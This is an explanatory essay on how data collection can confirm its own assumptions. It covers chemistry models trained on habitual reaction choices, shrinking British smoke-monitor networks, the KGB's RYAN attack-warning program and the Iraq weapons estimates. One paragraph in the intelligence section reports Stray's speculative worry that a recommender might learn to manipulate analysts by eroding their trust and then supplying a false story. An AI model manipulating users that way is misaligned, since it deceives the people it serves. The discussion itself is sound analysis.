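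The test somewhat favoured the random data, because the test reactions were random too. In a further experiment, Jia and colleagues ran 100 reactions that only one of the two models had predicted would work. For two amines, each model made such predictions, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 in 20. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one of the predicted reactions worked for each amine. Training on human choices therefore let the model find some successes but led it to miss many others.

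Chemists who need a reaction to work may prefer familiar conditions. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls this a rational strategy, but one that limits what a model can learn from the published data. Larger data sets don't necessarily solve the problem. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 experiments, but most of the reactions are difficult ones that a chemist had already tried without success. The researchers also have to deliberately include new reagents in their experiments until they have enough data for their recommendation tool to cover those reagents.

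### Britain's air-pollution monitors

Measurements can influence what people measure for decades afterward. Suppose a town has two pollution monitors, one reading 40 and the other 20, and pollution halves at both sites. The average across the two sites falls from 30 to 15. If the council closes the cleaner site in the meantime, the recorded average falls only to 20.

Britain's network for monitoring black smoke, a measure of fine particles in the air, opened in 1961 with about 1,200 sites and shrank as the air improved. Zidek, Shaddick and Taylor (2014) studied the network in *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection*. Of the 624 sites in their study that were operating in 1970, 193 remained in 1996. The sites that closed had been cleaner than those that stayed open, and the few new ones were dirtier. The official averages therefore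 understated how much the air had improved.

To correct this, Zidek and colleagues used each site's readings to estimate its chance of staying open from one year to the next. They multiplied these chances to get the probability that a site would survive to a given year, then weighted each surviving site by the inverse of that probability, so that the few clean sites that stayed open also represented the many that had closed. For 1996, this lowered the average from 9.8 to 1.1 micrograms per cubic metre. The correction also reduced the estimated number of sites above a European guide value, from 211 to 189 in 1974 and from 12 to 3 in 1988.

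The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. When the researchers instead filled in the missing readings by extending each closed site's trend in a straight line, the 1996 average was 2.4. The adjusted figures also had no margins of error, even though by 1996 they depended heavily on a few clean sites.

None of these methods covers places that never had a monitor. *A general theory for preferential sampling in environmental networks* (Watson, Zidek and Shaddick, 2018) models both the pollution and the choice of sites in the same network. When the analysis included only places that had been monitored at some point, allowing for the choice of sites made almost no difference to the estimates. Most sites had run for long enough that the model could predict the readings they would have given after closing.

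They then added points every 5 kilometres across Great Britain, so that the model could treat the absence of a monitor as a sign of cleaner air. The estimated national average fell to about a quarter of its previous level. Without the extra points, the model had given the Scottish Highlands roughly the average of the monitored sites, although the region had almost no industry. But the margins of error in unmonitored areas were so wide that they included the earlier, higher estimates. The lower national figure depends on an assumption about why officials left those areas out, and only measurements there could confirm that assumption.

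Placing monitors where the air is worst makes sense for enforcing legal limits. It becomes a problem when other people use the same readings to estimate average exposure or the health effects of pollution. Zidek and colleagues advise adding temporary monitors if a network no longer includes some ordinary sites.

### Narrower topics and false findings

AI may also affect which questions scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024, later revised for *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI, including older forms of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

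To measure breadth, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests more scientists were working on similar problems separately.

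AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and the study compares them with other papers, so it doesn't establish that science as a whole has become narrower. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully identify cause and effect. The most likely explanation they found was the availability of data. AI was more common in areas with plenty of data, but its use was almost unrelated to a topic's funding or earlier impact. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI may make searches close to existing knowledge more efficient while limiting searches further away, and concludes that the net effect on creativity is uncertain.

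Findings can all be true even if AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures to predict unknown ones, and its predictions would be no less accurate if biologists had neglected other subjects to work on proteins. The loss would be the questions left unstudied, and Hao and colleagues expect it to be greatest for questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce. Overlapping work can help expose errors because several teams check the same result, though it helps less if they all use the same data.

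Neglecting an area leads to a false finding when people treat the missing data as evidence, as when a chemist concludes from the crystal database that rare amines don't work. A few random experiments in the neglected area can distinguish neglect from self-confirming data. If the area was merely neglected, the results add knowledge and leave earlier conclusions intact. If the earlier data were self-confirming, the results contradict something people believed, as Jia and colleagues' experiments did.

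### AI systems that propose experiments

Some AI systems now suggest hypotheses as well as measurements. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* describes two of them, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which can generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the data. One use is to find approved drugs that might treat other diseases. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

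The fewer hypotheses a laboratory can test, the more it matters which ones it chooses. Suppose a system proposes and ranks 1,000 hypotheses, and the laboratory can test 50. If it tests the top 50, it learns how often highly ranked hypotheses are right but nothing about the other 950. If it instead used ten of its tests on random picks from the lower-ranked hypotheses, it would get only a rough check, because even if all ten failed, up to about a quarter of that group could still be right.

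Developers can also test whether an AI system judges research ideas as experts do. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. A model does well if it prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement with experts doesn't show that the preferred experiments would teach scientists more. For example, the students who kept to a pH of 8 agreed with the published work, but other values also produced crystals.

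### When experiments correct the model

The case for letting a model choose experiments is strongest when the results are quick and clear. If a model wrongly predicts that a mixture will form crystals, the chemist tries it, sees the failure, and adds it to the training data. The prediction doesn't affect whether crystals form. Active learning can also require few tests. In the example with a million mixtures, the model predicted 95% of them correctly after 12 tests. A chemist who needs one good recipe would have little reason to run more, even though the model had missed a group.

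If a model wrongly predicts that an experiment will fail, the error can still persist, as in the bail example, because nobody runs the experiment. A laboratory can correct such errors more easily than a court, because a wasted reaction usually harms nobody. Jia and colleagues recommend ruling out conditions that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and then drawing experiments at random from the rest.

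An experiment can't correct the model if its result never reaches the training data. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* reports that reaction data sets systematically leave out failed attempts. If 40 of a model's 100 recommendations work and chemists publish only those, the next model learns from 40 successes and no failures. Laboratories can avoid this by recording every attempt, as the laboratory in Jia and colleagues' study did.

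Some results also require judgment. Jia and colleagues graded each reaction on a four-point scale and counted only the top grade as a success. The person grading should therefore not know what the model predicted.

A fast test may also measure something other than what scientists want to know. A molecule that binds to a protein in a test tube may still fail as a drug, and a clinical trial can take years to show that. If developers retrain the model on test-tube results in the meantime, it will get better at finding molecules that bind, whether or not they help patients.

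## Operation RYAN: the KGB's search for signs of a nuclear attack

An intelligence service that fears a surprise attack can't test its prediction by experiment, and if it waits to see whether the attack comes, its warning will be too late. It has to choose which indirect signs to look for. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing to launch nuclear missiles. At the time, a KGB computer model showed Soviet power declining relative to American power.

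The main source on the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It never saw the model's data, and its description of the model depends on intelligence sources that the released text mostly doesn't name.

### A score for Soviet power

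The KGB developed the model, called VRYAN (a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack"), in the 1970s. The model measured what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of military, economic and political power. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves.

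The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

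KGB analysts linked the score to the risk of war by assuming that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. A score of 45 doesn't itself show that anyone intends to attack. If Soviet power grew by 10% and American power by 30%, a score of 60 would fall to about 51, and the analysts would read this as greater danger even if neither country had prepared for war. Data on budgets and currency reserves couldn't expose a mistake in the assumption, because they measured strength and not intentions. History was a better test. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union.

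Reports based on the model are said to have gone once a month to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. The Advisory Board suspected that the model's scientific appearance appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. It also passed on a claim that the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of its score falling below 40. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the scores, and could not say how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

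### Orders to KGB stations

In early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare a forecast of world trends, which indicated that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of officers that May that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He announced that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would work together to detect the preparations, in an effort called Operation RYAN. RYAN is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", and a longer form, VRYAN, adds the word for "surprise".

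The sequence fits a collection loop, but it doesn't prove that the forecast caused the operation. Fischer considers the origins unclear and suggests the operation may have been a response to American aircraft and warships, which had been approaching Soviet borders at irregular intervals since mid-February 1981, partly to keep Soviet commanders uncertain. Soviet leaders also remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

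KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some other countries received their first RYAN orders in November 1981. On 17 February 1983, Moscow sent the London station a more urgent telegram, telling officers to keep a continual watch and to start reporting every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Moscow was especially worried about the American Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany later that year, which it believed could reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes.

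According to *Forecasting Nuclear War* by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, the telegram set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where officials would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. They also had to watch the places where NATO governments made nuclear decisions or stored weapons. The telegram's text comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He published only its first page in the original Russian, but KGB annual reports and files from other Eastern bloc countries support his account.

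By October 1983 the KGB had filled seven binders with possible signs of an attack. These later became a catalogue of 292 signs, a total that Schaefer and colleagues date to both 1984–85 and May 1986. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) divides the signs into political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic areas. The signs include an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and politicians returning early from holiday. Others are much closer to an actual attack, such as crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that are not normally on alert.

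### Reports that officers doubted

Gordievsky called RYAN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports alarmed their superiors in Moscow, who asked for more.

The Advisory Board, which drew partly on Gordievsky's account, gives examples from London. In March 1984 the station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in southern England, and reported it to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That same month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after hearing a BBC report about cruise missiles. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on its list of signs, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

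Part of the problem was that the KGB had changed its rules on what to report, so an ordinary blood drive now counted as secret intelligence about nuclear war. KGB field reports also usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell when a cable repeated the morning's news. None of the political officers who worked on RYAN in London believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief, but the signs they reported reached Moscow without these doubts.

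The circle was not complete, however. The London station often failed to send its fortnightly report, and Moscow had to remind it. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, said the programme amounted to regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs. If many reports were like that, they should have calmed Moscow. The most detailed evidence of the circle also comes from a single station.

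Nobody has established that the stations' reports entered the VRYAN model. The Advisory Board writes that harmless information from public sources reached "the data base", but does not say whether this was the model's database. In the documented loop, people's fears determined what officers reported, and those people then took the reports as grounds for fear. According to a 1988 American intelligence estimate, the model's results may also have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

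### How much a sign should change a belief

Some signs in the catalogue also appear whenever NATO holds a large exercise. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much such a sign should count. It is the chance of seeing the sign if an attack is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if no attack is coming. Multiplying the earlier odds of an attack by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the odds that NATO is preparing an attack in a given month are 1 to 999, a chance of 0.1%. Suppose also that commanders cancel soldiers' leave in 90% of months with attack preparations and, because of exercises, in 30% of other months. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so after leave is cancelled, the odds are 3 to 999, a chance of 0.3%. If an analyst already knows that an exercise is under way, cancelled leave barely changes the odds, because commanders cancel leave for nearly every exercise.

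A longer list of signs doesn't help if the same exercise produces them all. Suppose officers see ten signs, each with a ratio of 3. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 3 ten times, which raises them by a factor of 59,049, and concludes that the chance of an attack is 98%. But if exercises always produce all ten signs together, and attack preparations do so 90% of the time, the ten signs together also have a ratio of 3, and the chance of an attack is still 0.3%.

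The absence of a sign is also evidence. In this example, the chance that soldiers keep their leave in a given month is 10% if an attack is coming and 70% if it is not. A month of normal leave therefore divides the odds of an attack by 7, while cancelled leave multiplies them by only 3. An analyst who receives only alarming reports never sees the stronger evidence, which is against an attack.

Schaefer and colleagues find no indication that the KGB or its East German partners ranked the signs or gave them numerical weights. The documents also don't show how many signs would have led analysts to predict an attack. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 signs to some degree, but they didn't report what those signs had shown. Both services would have preferred an agent with access to an American decision to attack, but neither had one.

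The KGB made some allowance for exercises. One entry in its catalogue counts unusual activity among NATO staff as a sign only if a large exercise does not explain it. But another entry lists extensive exercises as a sign, and a third covers troops who stay in training areas under the pretext of an exercise, so an innocent explanation could also count as evidence of an attack. The KGB had reason to suspect exercises, since the Soviet Union had itself used one to hide its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

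### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It concluded a larger series of autumn exercises. Schaefer and colleagues compare these exercises with the KGB's catalogue and find several matches.

| Sign in the catalogue | What NATO did in autumn 1983 |
|---|---|
| C-5A and C-141 aircraft carry large numbers of US troops abroad | About 16,000 troops flew from the United States to Europe under radio silence |
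| Troops receive protective gear against weapons of mass destruction | Participants put on protective gear during simulated chemical attacks |
| Staff move to reserve command centres | Participants moved to an alternate war headquarters |
| Military communications change significantly | Staff used a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons |

The surviving catalogue dates from 1984, so it doesn't show which signs the KGB was counting during the exercise. Other events that autumn had innocent causes too. Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases, which followed the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut. It also noticed more coded messages between Washington and London, which concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

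On 8 or 9 November, according to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters sent its stations in Western Europe a telegram saying that American forces there had gone on alert. They had not. Headquarters listed several possible explanations, including the Beirut bombing, army manoeuvres and the countdown to a nuclear attack, and asked the stations to assess them. Moscow was therefore considering explanations other than an attack. Fischer notes that this telegram is missing from the collection that Gordievsky published.

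### How dangerous was 1983?

The Advisory Board had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets, but it found it hard to judge how much. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archers. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation, which analysts would have expected before any major attack on NATO.

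Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the danger is largely a myth. He writes that Warsaw Pact observers viewed the exercise calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. His claim about RYAN is compatible with the orders that the KGB's London station had been receiving since 1981, because collecting signs is easier than building a system to evaluate them. The KGB did not create a special division to coordinate the work until July 1984, and systematic collection in East Germany began only in 1985.

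Other evidence counts against panic among Soviet leaders. Able Archer doesn't appear in the available Politburo records, and several senior Soviet officials later denied knowing of any preparations to strike first. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he didn't think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. But some records remain secret. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill in hospital, and important conversations may have taken place there without being written down.

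Contrary to Miles, Kaplan (2021) argues in *Apocalypse Averted* that the two sides came closer to nuclear war than historians had known, citing newly declassified American documents. Intelligence released that year suggests that the commander of Soviet air forces in Poland ordered his units to prepare to use nuclear weapons immediately. An accident or a more aggressive American response could have made such an alert dangerous even if leaders in Moscow expected no attack. No available evidence shows that the Soviet Union was about to strike first, but historians cannot rule out that the episode could have escalated.

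The case for a self-reinforcing cycle in KGB reporting doesn't depend on how close the two sides came to war. If Miles is right, the cycle frightened Soviet leaders less than Gordievsky believed.

### Markus Wolf's doubts

Markus Wolf ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which had agents inside NATO headquarters. In his memoirs, he called the preparations for a surprise attack "a burdensome waste of time", though he followed orders and set up a situation centre to watch for signs. A spy chief writing after the Cold War had reason to present himself as a sceptic, so his notes from the time are better evidence. After talks with the KGB in August 1984, he wrote that officers must constantly assess whether events were really a crisis. He also warned that Soviet plans for using computers might never be carried out. At the talks, the KGB's Lev Shapkin worried about being deceived by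 the signs and said that the list of them needed revision.

Wolf's agents could have provided an independent check on the KGB's signs. One of them, Rainer Rupp, later said he had told his handlers during Able Archer that he saw no preparations for an attack, but historians can confirm only part of his story. The two services also knew in detail how NATO planned to detect and respond to a Warsaw Pact attack. Schaefer and colleagues report that this knowledge did not reassure the services, because they decided that NATO could use the same arrangements to launch its own attack.

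The Advisory Board reports that KGB officers nevertheless sensed less urgency by mid-1984, and that by early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. The expected attack had not come, the search had presumably found no firm evidence, and some of the most suspicious leaders had died or lost their posts. The KGB kept collecting information anyway, and was still compiling monthly RYAN reports in April 1989.

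### What American analysts did not look for

According to the Advisory Board, American analysts made the opposite mistake. In May and August 1984 they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they dismissed talk of war as propaganda. The board thought the evidence did not justify such certainty.

Part of the problem was that when analysts had no information on whether a Soviet unit had raised its readiness, they apparently assumed that it had not. Model developers make the same mistake when they record untested patients as healthy. American warning systems also focused on signs that would appear one or two months before a war, and analysts paid less attention to slower economic and military changes. Double agents revealed that Warsaw Pact spies had changed what they were looking for, but nobody linked this to the warning system's list of key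 indicators.

To explain why such errors last, the board quoted the CIA director's Senior Review Panel, which had studied earlier intelligence failures in 1983. The panel found that analysts were slow to revise early judgments, and that this "narrowed collection requirements" and kept priorities tied to outdated ideas. The board saw the same pattern in the war scare. Even after 1984, when new evidence divided analysts, no one ordered a comprehensive effort to collect more.

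The officers running Able Archer therefore had no guidance on Soviet fears. When Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the Soviet air alert, he recommended against raising American readiness. The board considered this decision lucky but ill-informed.

### Weighing scenarios by the cost of error

The Advisory Board proposed that, on questions vital to national survival, analysts should set out every major explanation instead of settling on one. Analysts would give each a rough probability and assess the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The board suggested three explanations for Soviet behaviour in 1984. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the method works.

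| Explanation | Probability | Harm from wrongly rejecting it | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders used propaganda to slow the American arms build-up | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A power struggle in Moscow made it useful to exaggerate the American threat | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Soviet leaders really feared a first strike | 15% | 100 | 15 |

The third explanation is the least likely here but the most dangerous to ignore, because a provocative American exercise could lead frightened leaders to strike first. If analysts gave only the most likely explanation, they would report that the war scare was probably propaganda and leave out this danger.

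RYAN shows a weakness in the method. A KGB officer could have given an American attack a one-in-a-thousand chance and still put it at the top of the list, because missing it would have been catastrophic. A full assessment also has to include the harm of wrongly accepting an explanation. The board judged that if the United States mistakenly believed the Soviets were afraid, it would be unlikely to do anything that made war more likely. But the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if it mistakenly believed an American attack was coming.

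Comparing explanations can also show which signs are worth collecting. Angry speeches about American aggression were likely under all three explanations, so they did little to show which was right. Measures that required sacrifice were more informative. In 1984 the Soviet leadership kept army trucks away from the harvest for the first time since 1968, which made it harder to bring in food. CIA director William Casey wrote to President Reagan in June 1984 that the great sacrifice involved in such measures made Soviet expressions of concern look more genuine.

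## Intelligence analysis today: software that ranks reports and suggests targets

Moscow sent KGB officers in London a list of signs to report. Software can now learn what an analyst wants to see without being given a list, by recording which reports the analyst opens. In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that such software could bias both what analysts read and what intelligence agencies collect.

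Agencies want the software because analysts receive far more material than they can read. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which helped fund Stray's article, has asked researchers to automate a daily report for each intelligence worker, similar to the US president's briefing. The software would have to choose reports before the analyst searched for anything. Computer scientists call this *recommendation* and the software a recommender.

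### The reading loop

Software can't directly measure whether a report matters to an analyst's work. Most recommenders therefore rely on engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent on an item, and show more of what got a response before.

Suppose an agency receives equal numbers of reports about missiles and cyberattacks, and both topics matter equally. By chance, an analyst's first list contains six missile reports and four cyber reports. The software divides each new list in proportion to the analyst's clicks on the previous one. If the analyst opens half of each kind, the split stays at 60 to 40. But reading about missiles may make missile reports seem more important. If the analyst opens 60% of the missile reports and 40% of the cyber reports each time, missile reports make up 69% of the next list and 88% of the list after four rounds.

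The loop can also involve a group of users. Recommenders usually treat one user's click as a sign that others will want the same item, and people click more on items near the top of a list. Stray cites music recommendation experiments in which an initially random ranking led to large differences in popularity. A team of analysts could come to favour one report in the same way.

Developers can correct for an item's position in a list by estimating how often people would have clicked on it in other positions. Correcting for the software's effect on an analyst's beliefs is harder, because there is no similar baseline for what the analyst would have thought without it. Showing more varied reports may not help either, since the usual methods measure how similar reports are, and two reports on different subjects can rest on the same mistaken assumption.

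The article's title refers to a more speculative danger, that a recommender able to plan ahead might learn to change its users so that they click more. Stray imagines a recommender that shows people conflicting accounts until they stop trusting any of them, then offers a false story that explains everything.

### The collection loop

Analysts also influence *tasking*, the instructions for what satellites, intercept stations and human agents should collect. An analyst who has read mostly about missiles is likely to ask for more information about missiles. The new reports then join the pool the recommender chooses from.

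This loop is slower, because a click registers immediately but recruiting an agent can take years. Stray thinks it may also be more consequential. If analysts' requests shift incoming reports from an even split to 70% missiles, an analyst who ignores the recommender and reads at random will still see mostly missile reports. Repairing the ranking software would not supply the cyber reports that nobody collected.

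Analysts can't easily notice either loop, because both change the beliefs an analyst would use to judge the list. Someone who has come to think that missiles are the main threat will find a list full of missile reports sensible. Settings that let users adjust their recommendations are therefore a weak safeguard, and few people use them on real systems. The collection loop is even harder to notice, because a report that no one collected can't appear on any list.

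This argument relies on research on recommenders, and nobody has measured either loop inside an intelligence agency. Much of the support comes from simulations that assume people's preferences move towards whatever they have seen. Simulations of several designs show users' reading becoming narrower, but field evidence is mixed. When researchers paid people to stay off social media for several weeks, political polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others. US rules also direct analysts, unlike social media users, to consider contrary evidence and other explanations. In the experiments on AI advice described earlier, people's judgments drifted towards a biased model's, which makes the first step plausible, but those participants weren't choosing what to collect.

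### Iraq before 2003

The best-documented precedent, which involved no AI, is the assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical weapons and had started making more. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. The only chemical munitions they recovered dated from before then.

Paul Pillar coordinated American intelligence assessments on Iraq from 2000 to 2005. In a 2006 article that Stray quotes, he compared the analyst's task to searching "a field of rocks" without the resources to turn over every one. If policymakers keep asking about certain rocks, agencies concentrate on those and write many reports about them. The number of reports alone then makes whatever lies under those rocks look like a bigger part of the problem than it is.

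Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) called Pillar's article required reading. A response from the think tank FPRI (2006) ridiculed Pillar for suggesting that the administration had perverted the intelligence process while he looked on. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) had already reported no evidence that political pressure made analysts change their judgments. The CIA's head of analysis told the committee that policymakers' repeated questions had concerned terrorism, not Iraq's weapons.

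That finding doesn't refute Pillar's point about attention, because analysts can answer every question honestly and still produce a lopsided body of reports. But it means policymakers' questions may explain less about the weapons estimates than about other parts of the case for war.

The agencies' instructions are stronger evidence of bias in collection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the directives on what American collectors should ask human sources about Iraq's weapons. Every question presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and none was meant to find out whether it did. A source who knew of no programme would have had little to say when asked about the size of one.

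### More pictures of the same trucks

The belief that Iraq had restarted production rested mainly on satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots. In the 1980s, Iraq had used a distinctive type of tanker truck to escort shipments of chemical weapons. When analysts saw trucks of this type in the spring of 2002, they reasoned as follows:

1. The trucks indicated that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
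2. There was so much movement that Iraq must already have distributed the weapons to its forces.
3. To have that many weapons, Iraq must have made new ones within the past year.

Agencies had earlier put Iraq's stockpile at 100 metric tons or less. In October 2002 they raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year". Seven intelligence reports did say that Iraq was making chemical agents again, but analysts didn't consider them highly reliable. The higher estimate came largely from the reasoning about the trucks, not from any direct report of a larger stockpile. Even if each step above had been 80% likely given the one before it, the conclusion would have had only about a 51% chance of being true.

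In 2005, a presidential commission that investigated the failure also concluded that at least part of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the extra satellite pictures analysts received. Until 2000, American satellites had photographed Iraq mainly to support patrols of the no-fly zones. Collection aimed at Iraq's suspected weapons more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and in March 2002 it expanded over Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. Analysts began to see more activity that same month.

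Suppose, for example, that a known weapons site and an ordinary ammunition depot each have a tanker truck present one day in ten.

| | Pictures before | Trucks seen before | Pictures after | Trucks seen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons site | 10 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Ordinary depot | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |

Sightings quadruple although nothing has changed on the ground. At the weapons site, an analyst can divide sightings by the number of pictures and see that the rate is still 10%. The depot has no earlier rate, so the two sightings there look like new activity. One of the most important real sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, resembled the depot. Satellites had not photographed it regularly before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons.

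After the war, imagery analysts looked at Al Musayyib again, using site inspections and interviews with its former commanders. They concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

### Disputes about the satellite images

CIA analysts told the commission in March 2005 that extra pictures could not be the whole explanation, because they had seen activity fall in late 2002 while satellites were still taking more pictures than before. This is good evidence that truck movements really varied during 2002, but it doesn't show how busy the newly photographed depots had been before that spring.

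Even if activity really had increased, chemical weapons need not have been the reason. American agencies thought that Iraq was moving munitions because it expected an American attack. If those munitions were conventional, American war preparations caused some of the activity that analysts read as evidence of a chemical programme. In the terms used for health scores, that would be a changed outcome as well as a lopsided record.

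People involved also disagreed about whether analysts knew collection had grown. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, one analyst said regular meetings with collectors had let analysts judge whether they were seeing new activity or only the effect of new collection. Two CIA analysts from the office covering the region said they hadn't noticed any increase in collection. The commission blamed poor communication between the two groups.

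Analysts can review older images of a site and still disagree about whether activity there is unusual. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that a line of trucks at an Iraqi vaccine institute was a sight the United States almost never saw there. One imagery analyst had reviewed pictures of the site and thought the activity was routine. The analyst responsible for the site then did his own historical review and still considered it unusual. Their agency had no procedure for an independent review, and Powell never learned of the disagreement.

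The Iraq case fits most of a collection loop. Officials believed in a weapons programme and ordered more pictures, and analysts took the results as stronger evidence for it. It is less clear whether the stronger belief led to more collection. The CIA greatly increased its work with human sources from late summer 2002, but preparations for war would have led it to do that anyway.

### AI in tasking and targeting

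In 2002, people decided where the satellites should look. *The Collection Edge*, a 2020 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how AI could take over much of that work by forecasting what an agency will need to collect, choosing the best sensor and scheduling the mission. It also describes "tip and cue", in which a detection by one system automatically prompts another to collect more. For example, if a radar satellite detects a vehicle, software might direct a camera satellite to photograph the same place.

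Automatic cueing could shorten the collection loop from months to minutes, without waiting for an analyst to change her mind. It could also correct an error quickly if the second sensor can show that the first was wrong, as when a sharper picture reveals that a suspected missile launcher is a crane. But it wouldn't have helped much with the Iraqi trucks, because a sharper picture would still have shown a water tanker.

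CSIS also expects models to learn from how analysts assigned sensors in the past, so that routine tasking needs fewer people. A model trained on American tasking from 2002 would have learned to look for chemical weapons at depots with tanker trucks, and might have kept doing so after the analysts who made those choices had left. The brief presents this use of models as a possibility, so it isn't evidence of what agencies do now. It does say that AI was already labelling satellite images and drone video in 2020.

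Some current systems predict attacks. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate. That figure is weak evidence of how well the product predicts rare events. If an attack happens on one day in a thousand, a model that always predicts peace is right 99.9% of the time. The figure could also be misleading if the company learned outcomes mainly in places that people watched because of its predictions, just as a medical model's measured accuracy can be misleading if most of the patients tested are ones it flagged.

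Rhombus officials describe a case of the opposite effect. They say that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their system identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons. If so, wider data corrected a frightening interpretation instead of confirming it.

Watching a rival more closely can also change what the rival does. The New Republic quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He warns that if AI could continuously track a country's nuclear forces, that country might doubt that it could retaliate after an attack. This would give it more reason to strike first. It might also disperse its missiles or put crews on alert, and a system built to detect attack preparations could flag those precautions as a threat, much as the KGB saw a threat in NATO's exercises.

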